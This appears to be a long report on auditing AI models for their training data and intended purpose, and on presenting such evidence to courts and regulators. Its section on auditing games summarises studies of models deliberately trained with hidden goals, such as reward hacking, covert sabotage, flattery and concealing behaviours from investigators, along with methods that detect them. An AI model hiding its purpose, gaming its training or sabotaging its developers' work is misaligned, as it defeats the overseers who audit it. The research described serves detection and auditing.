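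A model's behaviour does not reliably show what it was built for. An auditor who tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o without knowing its history might conclude that somebody had trained it on extremist text, although its fine-tuning data contained only programming. A developer could accidentally produce a similar model by using a batch of poor training examples.

The pattern of bad behaviour may still offer a clue to the training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made training sets from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. The harm spread more strongly to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. A model that behaves worst when tutoring was therefore probably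 trained on tutoring examples, but the auditor can't be confident about which subject those examples covered.

The same result counts slightly against CrowdStrike's explanation. Political training presumably consists mostly of conversation, and writing code is a different task. Betley and colleagues also showed that training on bad code can lead to bad opinions, but CrowdStrike's explanation requires the reverse effect, in which political attitudes lead to bad code. That effect could occur for similar reasons, but the experiments with GPT-4o did not test for it.

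### Auditing games

Developers rarely confirm or deny what an auditor infers about their purposes, so researchers train a model for a purpose they choose and see whether others can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers. They challenged four teams to discover the goal, and three succeeded.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data, and an outside auditor of a closed model has neither. The agents may also do worse on a new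 case, because the researchers used this game to develop them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more varied purposes. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

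| What the investigator could do besides chat with the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue a wide range of raw text openings | 58.0% |
| Have the model write a wide range of users' messages | 53.2% |
| Supply a wide range of first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods don't require the model's weights, but many commercial chat services don't allow these methods. The methods worked well only when a second AI model wrote the varied inputs. Investigators that had to write their own inputs did no better than with chat alone.

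Methods that used the weights gave mixed results. On models trained more lightly to hide the behaviour, they raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference when it had learned from example conversations. On models trained harder to hide it, they made the investigator slightly worse. One reason was that the attempt to make models more honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads.

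The hardest models to investigate had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. A commercial developer that wanted to hide a model's purpose could train it the same way as the hardest group, so 22.2% may be the more relevant figure.

A model's purpose is also easier to infer when the resulting behaviour appears often. Investigators easily found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery. They rarely found one that appeared only with Anthropic researchers, to whom the model gave nothing but praise. When investigators had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, investigators identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the lighter training against confession.

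Every model in that study had something to find, so the study couldn't measure a false positive rate. A smaller test at Anthropic, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), included two harmless models alongside three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work but not trained to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do that one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

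On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other bad behaviour. The researcher found the examples by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. An average over many tasks can likewise hide a model's purpose if the model pursues it only for one customer or in one kind of work.

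### Traces of fine-tuning

An auditor who has the weights of a model from before and after fine-tuning can look for the developer's emphasis without provoking any particular behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 samples of random text and compare their activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads. For each of the first five tokens, they take the average difference:

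δ̄ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, and its varied content largely cancels out in the average, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it reads. Minder and colleagues translate this shift into words, or scale it up and add it while the model answers a question. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and with the larger shift added, the model answered a request for a joke with the start of a baking manual.

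Researchers tested 33 models with known fine-tuning data. An AI agent that had these results and could send each pair of models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent limited to conversation did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent got most of the details of the fine-tuning, such as particular false facts, right for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

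The trace seems to arise because all the fine-tuning examples share a theme. Training teaches the model to always favour that theme because doing so slightly improves its predictions. Mixing in other material removes this advantage. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents, the trace became much weaker, and with equal amounts of each the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method therefore suits a model adapted for one narrow job. It is unlikely to reveal one aim among the many in a large company's post-training, and a developer can easily defeat it.

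Even a clear trace shows only what a model was trained on, not why. The agent correctly concluded that one model had learned from risky investment advice, with a strong bias towards speculative strategies. Researchers had made the model to study emergent misalignment, but a regulator might suspect that a fraudulent financial adviser had built it, and nothing in its weights could have shown which was true.

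## Presenting the findings to a regulator or court

An auditor presenting a test result to a judge or regulator has to explain how much more probable the result makes the auditor's claim, and whether that claim is the one at issue under the law. For example, a court may want to know whether a model contains a song, when the auditor has tested whether the developer trained the model on it.

### From a test result to a probability

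Suppose a publisher suspects that a developer trained a model on one of its textbooks. Before any testing, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the publisher is right. An auditor uses a membership inference test that flags 3% of texts that were in the training data and 1% of texts that were not. The test flags the textbook.

In 1,000 disputes like this one, the publisher would be right in 200, and the test would flag the book in 6 of those. It would also flag the book in 8 of the 800 disputes where the publisher is wrong. The developer would therefore have used 6 of the 14 flagged books, so a flag raises the probability that the publisher is right from 20% to 43%. The publisher's claim is still more likely to be false than true, even though the false positive rate is only 1%.

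If the real false positive rate is 3%, the test flags 24 of the 800 unused books. The developer used 6 of the 30 flagged books, or 20%, so the result gives the judge no evidence that the developer used the textbook. An auditor can easily make an error of this size by measuring the false positive rate on texts that are harder to predict than the textbook.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers more quickly:

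odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%, while a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 250, a probability of 99.6%. A long extracted passage, or a planted string that ranks first among thousands of alternatives, can provide evidence as strong as the second ratio.

| Probability before the test | After a likelihood ratio of 1 | After 3 | After 1,000 |
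|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.9% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 42.9% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 75.0% | 99.9% |

The starting probability depends on matters outside the auditor's expertise, such as whether a witness is credible. The auditor should therefore report the likelihood ratio and show what it implies for several starting probabilities. A common mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to treat a 1% false positive rate as a 99% chance that the developer used the book.

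The error rates are also estimates. If the auditor got the 1% rate from 10 false alarms in 1,000 unused texts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The probability that the textbook was used in training could then be between 29% and 61%, even if the comparison texts were perfectly chosen.

Very large likelihood ratios often don't account for ordinary mistakes. A model may have a one in a trillion chance of producing a long passage by luck. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the product found the passage through a web search during the test, the likelihood ratio for training can't exceed 1,000. Testing with the search tool switched off strengthens such a case more than extracting another page.

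Courts differ in how strong the evidence must be. In civil cases in England and the United States, a claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If the claim has a 20% probability before the evidence is considered, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 4 to meet that standard. German civil courts generally require the judge to be convinced, which is a higher standard.

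US federal judges also decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, one factor they consider is the method's known or potential error rate. This is a problem for membership tests on ordinary published text because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, nobody can guarantee the false positive rate for a particular text.

### Several tests on one model

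An auditor might run three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiply the results to get 27. That would raise a prior probability of 20% to 87%. The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on the others more likely.

Membership tests on the same model are rarely independent, because most of them use the same token probabilities. A passage full of stock phrases has a low loss and few surprising words, so both a plain loss test and Min-K% may flag it even if the developer never trained on it.

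The correct ratio for two positive results, A and B, is

likelihood ratio of A and B = likelihood ratio of A × P(B given A, if the claim is true) / P(B given A, if the claim is false)

Suppose test A has a likelihood ratio of 3. When A correctly flags a text, B also flags it 90% of the time. When A gives a false alarm, B repeats it 80% of the time. If both tests flag a text, B's result multiplies the ratio by only 90/80, or 1.125. The probability rises from 43% to 46%, whereas treating the tests as independent would give 69%.

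Results from tests that look different can also share a cause. Training a model to imitate Claude's style can by itself make it call itself Claude, so the style and the name may not be two separate signs of distillation. Similarly, if ten membership tests all compare old books with new ones, the effect of a book's age could be misread as evidence of training in all ten.

Pieces of evidence are more useful together when they would be wrong for different reasons. For example, a company's account records may be incomplete, and two models may share errors because their developers used the same public data, but neither problem makes the other more likely.

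The safest approach is to treat the whole set of tests as one test. The auditor decides in advance what counts as a positive result, such as at least two flags out of three, and measures how often the set gives a false alarm on models with known training data. The auditor should report every test that failed to flag the text, since each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

### What EU law requires developers to disclose

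Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

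In its template for the summary, the Commission asks providers to name large public datasets and describe other sources. For scraped data, it asks most providers to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Providers give the size of the data only in broad ranges, and they don't have to list individual works.

If the summary names a dataset known to contain a novel, that is better evidence that the model was trained on the novel than most membership tests could provide, although the developer may have filtered the dataset. A local newspaper's absence from the list of domains is only weak evidence that its articles weren't used, because its website may have been too small to be listed. An auditor can also compare the summary with the model's abilities. A developer that reports almost no code in its training data would have to explain why its model is unusually good at programming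 in every format.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can order corrective measures or restrict a model's sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information.

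Because of these powers, an outside finding can be useful even if it is too weak to settle a lawsuit. A probability of 43%, for example, may be a good reason to ask the developer for its records. The Commission must specify what information it wants, and an audit can help it ask a precise question. "Did you use this publisher's catalogue, and where did you get it?" is easier to answer, and harder to evade, than a general question about books.

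### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information, so a developer can operate an anonymous model without treating the model itself as personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, as quoted in IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. Authorities have to judge each case separately and examine the documented risk of identification.

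Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* describes two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, taking into account methods such as membership inference and inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). The likelihood of obtaining it through queries must also be insignificant. The legal assessment therefore includes tests that researchers developed to study privacy.

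The opinion applies these conditions to every person whose data the developer used, so a good average isn't enough. A membership test that identifies a few people with certainty undermines a claim of anonymity more than a test with the same AUC that gives only weak evidence about everyone. An auditor should report how many people a test identifies at a very low false positive rate, and examine unusual records separately, because models often memorise these more easily than their length or frequency would suggest.

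A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is anonymous, just as a failed extraction doesn't prove that a developer left a book out of the training data. In either case, the method may have been too weak. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documentation, and an authority that can't confirm it may conclude that the developer has not met its duty of accountability.

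The answer may also depend on who has the model. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB now takes a "relative" approach, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under this approach, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft for public consultation. If authorities apply the same reasoning to models, a test that used only a chat window will provide little evidence about whether the model is anonymous for somebody who has the weights.

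### How courts have used outputs

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other on cases involving material generated by AI models. They reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works.

In GEMA v OpenAI, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had led OpenAI's models to reproduce much of the lyrics. The Munich Regional Court compared these outputs with the lyrics, which had been in the training data. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be due to chance. Using extraction as a statistical test relies on essentially the same argument, though the court didn't calculate a probability.

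The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the users' prompts were simple. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

If OpenAI had denied training on the lyrics, the outputs would still have been strong evidence that it used some copy of them. But popular lyrics appear on many websites, so the outputs could not have shown which copy. The court didn't need to know this, because it was asking whether the models contained the lyrics.

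In Getty Images v Stability AI, some of the model's outputs contained distorted versions of Getty's watermarks. A model is very unlikely to produce a photo agency's watermark unless it was trained on images containing it, so these outputs were good evidence that the training data included watermarked photographs. Stability AI accepted that it had used at least some of Getty's images. During the trial, however, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and testing outputs could not have provided that evidence.

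The High Court found that some watermarks produced by early versions of the model infringed Getty's trade marks, but described its findings as limited. It rejected the claim that the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store them. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and the technical findings need not conflict. Memorisation varies so much between models and between works that an expert should avoid general statements about whether models contain their training data. The probability that the model at issue reproduces the work at issue from a stated prompt is more useful.

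### Proposals to presume that a work was used

Rights holders complain that they have to prove what only the developer knows. Under a bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025, a court would presume that the developer had used a protected work if a sign from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer could then present evidence to the contrary.

In a non-binding resolution in March 2026, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a related presumption of use, which would apply when a developer had not met its transparency obligations. The French approach instead starts from evidence about the work. The Parliament's presumption would be less likely to affect a developer with complete and public records.

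Under the French rule, the outcome would depend largely on what judges consider plausible. The flagged textbook's 43% probability might be enough, even though the publisher would lose under an ordinary standard of proof. A large publisher could also test its whole catalogue, and the developer might have to rebut every false positive. Judges could reduce this problem by requiring a measured error rate before they accept a membership test as a sign of use.

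A presumption that the model was trained on a work also makes the developer's records more important, because the developer has to show that the work is absent from trillions of tokens. The court would first need to decide whether paraphrases and translations count as the work.

### Whose word decides a product's purpose

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This is close to the declared purpose, though the technical documentation may also contain evidence of the design purpose. A capability profile can give a regulator a reason to ask for these documents, but it can't replace them.

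The EU kept this approach when it amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changes the definition of a safety component. That definition helps determine whether a system is high-risk and has to meet stricter rules. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Under the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text), the provider decides what that purpose is. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider can't avoid the rules merely by describing a dangerous component as a convenience.

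US law on medical devices gives the design more weight. Under a Food and Drug Administration rule (21 CFR 801.4), a product's intended use depends on the objective intent of those legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators may infer that intent from what these people say, "the design or composition of the article" or how they distribute it. A company's knowledge that doctors use its device for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself to show that the company intended that use, and the same limit makes sense for AI.

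Suppose a company sells a wristband "for general wellness", but has trained its software on heart recordings labelled by cardiologists and tuned it to detect a dangerous rhythm. Under the US rule, the regulator could use the training and tuning as evidence that the company intended a medical use. Under the AI Act's definition, an investigator would start with the company's documents. Technical documentation that described the detector could contradict the advertisement.

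Even under the US rule, a strong ability is only part of the evidence. The wristband's software might detect the dangerous rhythm because it is good at analysing heart signals in general. Evidence that the company chose specialist data, set a medical target and rejected versions that missed it would be much more convincing.

### The ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned certain systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban can depend on a system's purpose, capability or safeguards, and which of these matters differs for providers and deployers. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority.

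A provider breaks the ban by placing a system on the market, or putting it into service, if the system's intended purpose is to produce the banned material. Doing so also breaks the ban if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material.

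For providers, a banned purpose can be enough for the ban to apply. Without one, the ban applies only if the system has the capability and its safeguards are inadequate. The European Union states in the recitals that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The table applies these rules to some imaginary products.

| Product | Likely position of the provider | Evidence that matters most |
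|---|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing photographs of other people | Banned because of its purpose | Advertisements, instructions and interface |
| A general image editor that produces the material on request, with no filter | Banned because the outcome is reproducible and there are no adequate safeguards | Repeated tests of the product |
| A similar editor with strong filters, which one user evades after great effort | Probably allowed, if the provider responds properly | Tests of the filters and records of the response |
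| A general model that produces the material only after a user retrains it | Probably allowed, if retraining counts as significant technical modification | The amount of work needed to change the model |

The second route refers to both training and capabilities, so an auditor's inferences have a direct legal role. For a program like DeepNude, the interface would already establish most of the case, and the lopsided training data would add support. For a general image editor, the same kind of inference could help show that the provider should have foreseen the result.

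To show that an outcome is reproducible, an auditor has to report how many attempts they made. If none of 300 attempts produces banned material, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate for that kind of prompt is below about 1%. That may still be too high for a popular service, since 1% of a million such requests is 10,000 images. The auditor also has to say how the prompts compare with what ordinary users would try, because the provider must consider foreseeable misuse and foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

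The auditor should test the complete product as well as the model. The recitals list safeguards that include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A lawful product can therefore include a model that is able to produce the material. The auditor needs records to assess safeguards that don't show in a model's answers, such as quick action by the provider on reports of misuse.

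An auditor also can't tell from an image whether the person depicted consented. The recitals call for systems intended to produce intimate images to be able to reliably collect and demonstrate that person's consent. An auditor can check whether a product asks for proof of consent, but will usually need the provider's records to check whether it verifies that proof.

An auditor needs legal advice before testing, especially where children are concerned. The recitals allow for evaluations of compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence, but an auditor can't assume that it does.

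The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives maximum fines of €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower one (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can also go directly to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until it adopts a final version, auditors should be careful with borderline terms such as "significant technical modification".

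### Records and verifiable training logs

Where records are available, they can reveal much more than outputs. In Kadrey v. Meta, authors including Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, sued Meta in California. Evidence disclosed in the case showed that Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and used them for training. Yet even prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. An outside auditor relying on extraction would have missed training that the records clearly showed. (In June 2025 the court ruled for Meta on whether that training was fair use, a separate legal question.)

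Outputs mattered even less in Bartz v. Anthropic, another California case. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. The company's records showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and no test of Claude could have established how it had obtained them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Regulators can also demand records about finished AI systems. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. Emails, product plans and training targets obtained this way can show why a developer wanted an ability.

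Records can contain errors introduced by the people or software that made them. The documentation for one Pythia model apparently named the wrong training dataset, and an outside test of the training order revealed the discrepancy. Records may also omit facts in dispute. For example, a developer may have a list of the websites it copied but not the dates when it copied them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) could improve these records. The draft suggests that developers map and inventory the data they plan to collect, and recommends that they timestamp scraped data. The Board aims to limit the collection of personal data and keep that data accurate, but the same records would also help a court determine whether a developer copied a page before or after its owner objected.

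A more ambitious approach is to keep a log of the training that another party can check. In a "proof of learning", the developer saves the model's weights at many points, together with the data and settings used between them. A verifier repeats each step from the saved weights and accepts it if

‖*θ*ₜ₊₁ − *g*(*θ*ₜ, *B*ₜ)‖ ≤ ε

Here *θ*ₜ is the weights before the step, *B*ₜ is the batch of training examples, and *g* is the rule for updating the weights. *θ*ₜ₊₁ is the next set of weights in the log, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will accept. The verifier needs this tolerance because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

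*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance. The developer first trains the model normally, including the disputed example. Then, for each step that used the example, the developer draws many batches that don't contain it and records in the log the one that would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. A verifier who repeats the calculation gets almost the same weights and accepts a false account of the training.

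Kong and colleagues could produce valid forged logs for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 87.8% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Their method works against any membership test, including the powerful likelihood ratio attack, because it doesn't change the model. They conclude that nobody can "go to court" with only a positive membership test.

That conclusion is too strong, because a forged log shows only that the developer could have produced nearly the same model without the example. A court can also look at download records, question staff and ask why the log appeared only after the lawsuit began. Still, the experiment shows that a log that passes the mathematical check is not conclusive by itself.

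The forgery also failed for unusual examples, because no combination of ordinary ones would move the weights in the same way. A randomly generated string in an article is unusual by design, so it may be harder to remove from a log than an ordinary paragraph. This is an extrapolation from small image models and would need to be tested on a large language model before anyone relied on it.

Developers can make logs harder to forge by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and its order with an independent party before training starts. Changing even one document later would change the fingerprint. In Kong and colleagues' method, the forger can choose substitute data only after learning how the real training changed the weights, so a deposit made before any training would block this method. The independent party would still need to confirm that the developer had not already trained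 the model in secret.

External tests, compelled records and logs are most useful together. A test can show a regulator which records to request, and the records can show where the data came from and why the developer wanted it. Further tests can then check whether the model's behavior is consistent with the records.

### What an audit report should state

Imagine an auditor who has found that a chatbot can reproduce a 300-word passage from a repair manual. The auditor's report could present the finding like this:

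- The claim is that the developer trained this version of the model on the passage or a close copy of it. The auditor does not claim that the developer downloaded the manual from the manufacturer's website.
- The null hypothesis is that the training data contained neither the passage nor a close copy.
- The auditor had access only to text. The report gives the model version, the dates, the settings and all 40 prompts, and includes every answer. The auditor confirmed with the provider that the search tool was off.
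- The auditor tried the same method on 50 similar passages that the manufacturer published after the model's release, and the model reproduced none of them. This alone shows, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate below about 6% for passages of that kind. The length of the match is further evidence against chance.
- The rival explanations are that the prompts gave away the wording, that another website quoted the passage, or that the model could guess it from standard safety warnings. The auditor checked the prompts, searched the web for copies and removed the warnings before measuring the match.
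- The conclusion would change if somebody found that the product could retrieve the manual during the test, or if the model reproduced similar passages that it could not have seen. Finding a copy of the passage on another website would leave the claim intact but make it harder to say where the developer got the text.

The first item needs the most care because readers tend to remember a broader claim than the evidence supports. "The developer stole the manual" combines claims about training, the source of the copy and the law, but the test addresses only the claim about training. A report on a model's purpose should likewise specify whether it concerns the provider's stated purpose, the model's design or what users do with it.

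The error rates should come from the complete method, including any choices the auditor made after seeing early results. If the auditor tried 200 passages and reported the one that matched best, the auditor has to disclose this, and the comparison should include the same search through 200 unused passages. If an error rate comes from open models, the auditor should name them and explain why they are similar enough to the model in dispute.

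The report should also disclose who paid for the audit and whether the auditor has an interest in the result. Readers needed to know about Tim O'Reilly's role in testing whether OpenAI used O'Reilly Media's books, even though it didn't make the results wrong. The other side's expert should receive the code, the comparison texts and the saved outputs, under a confidentiality order if necessary. A commercial model may change or disappear before the hearing, and the saved material may then be the only way to check the work.
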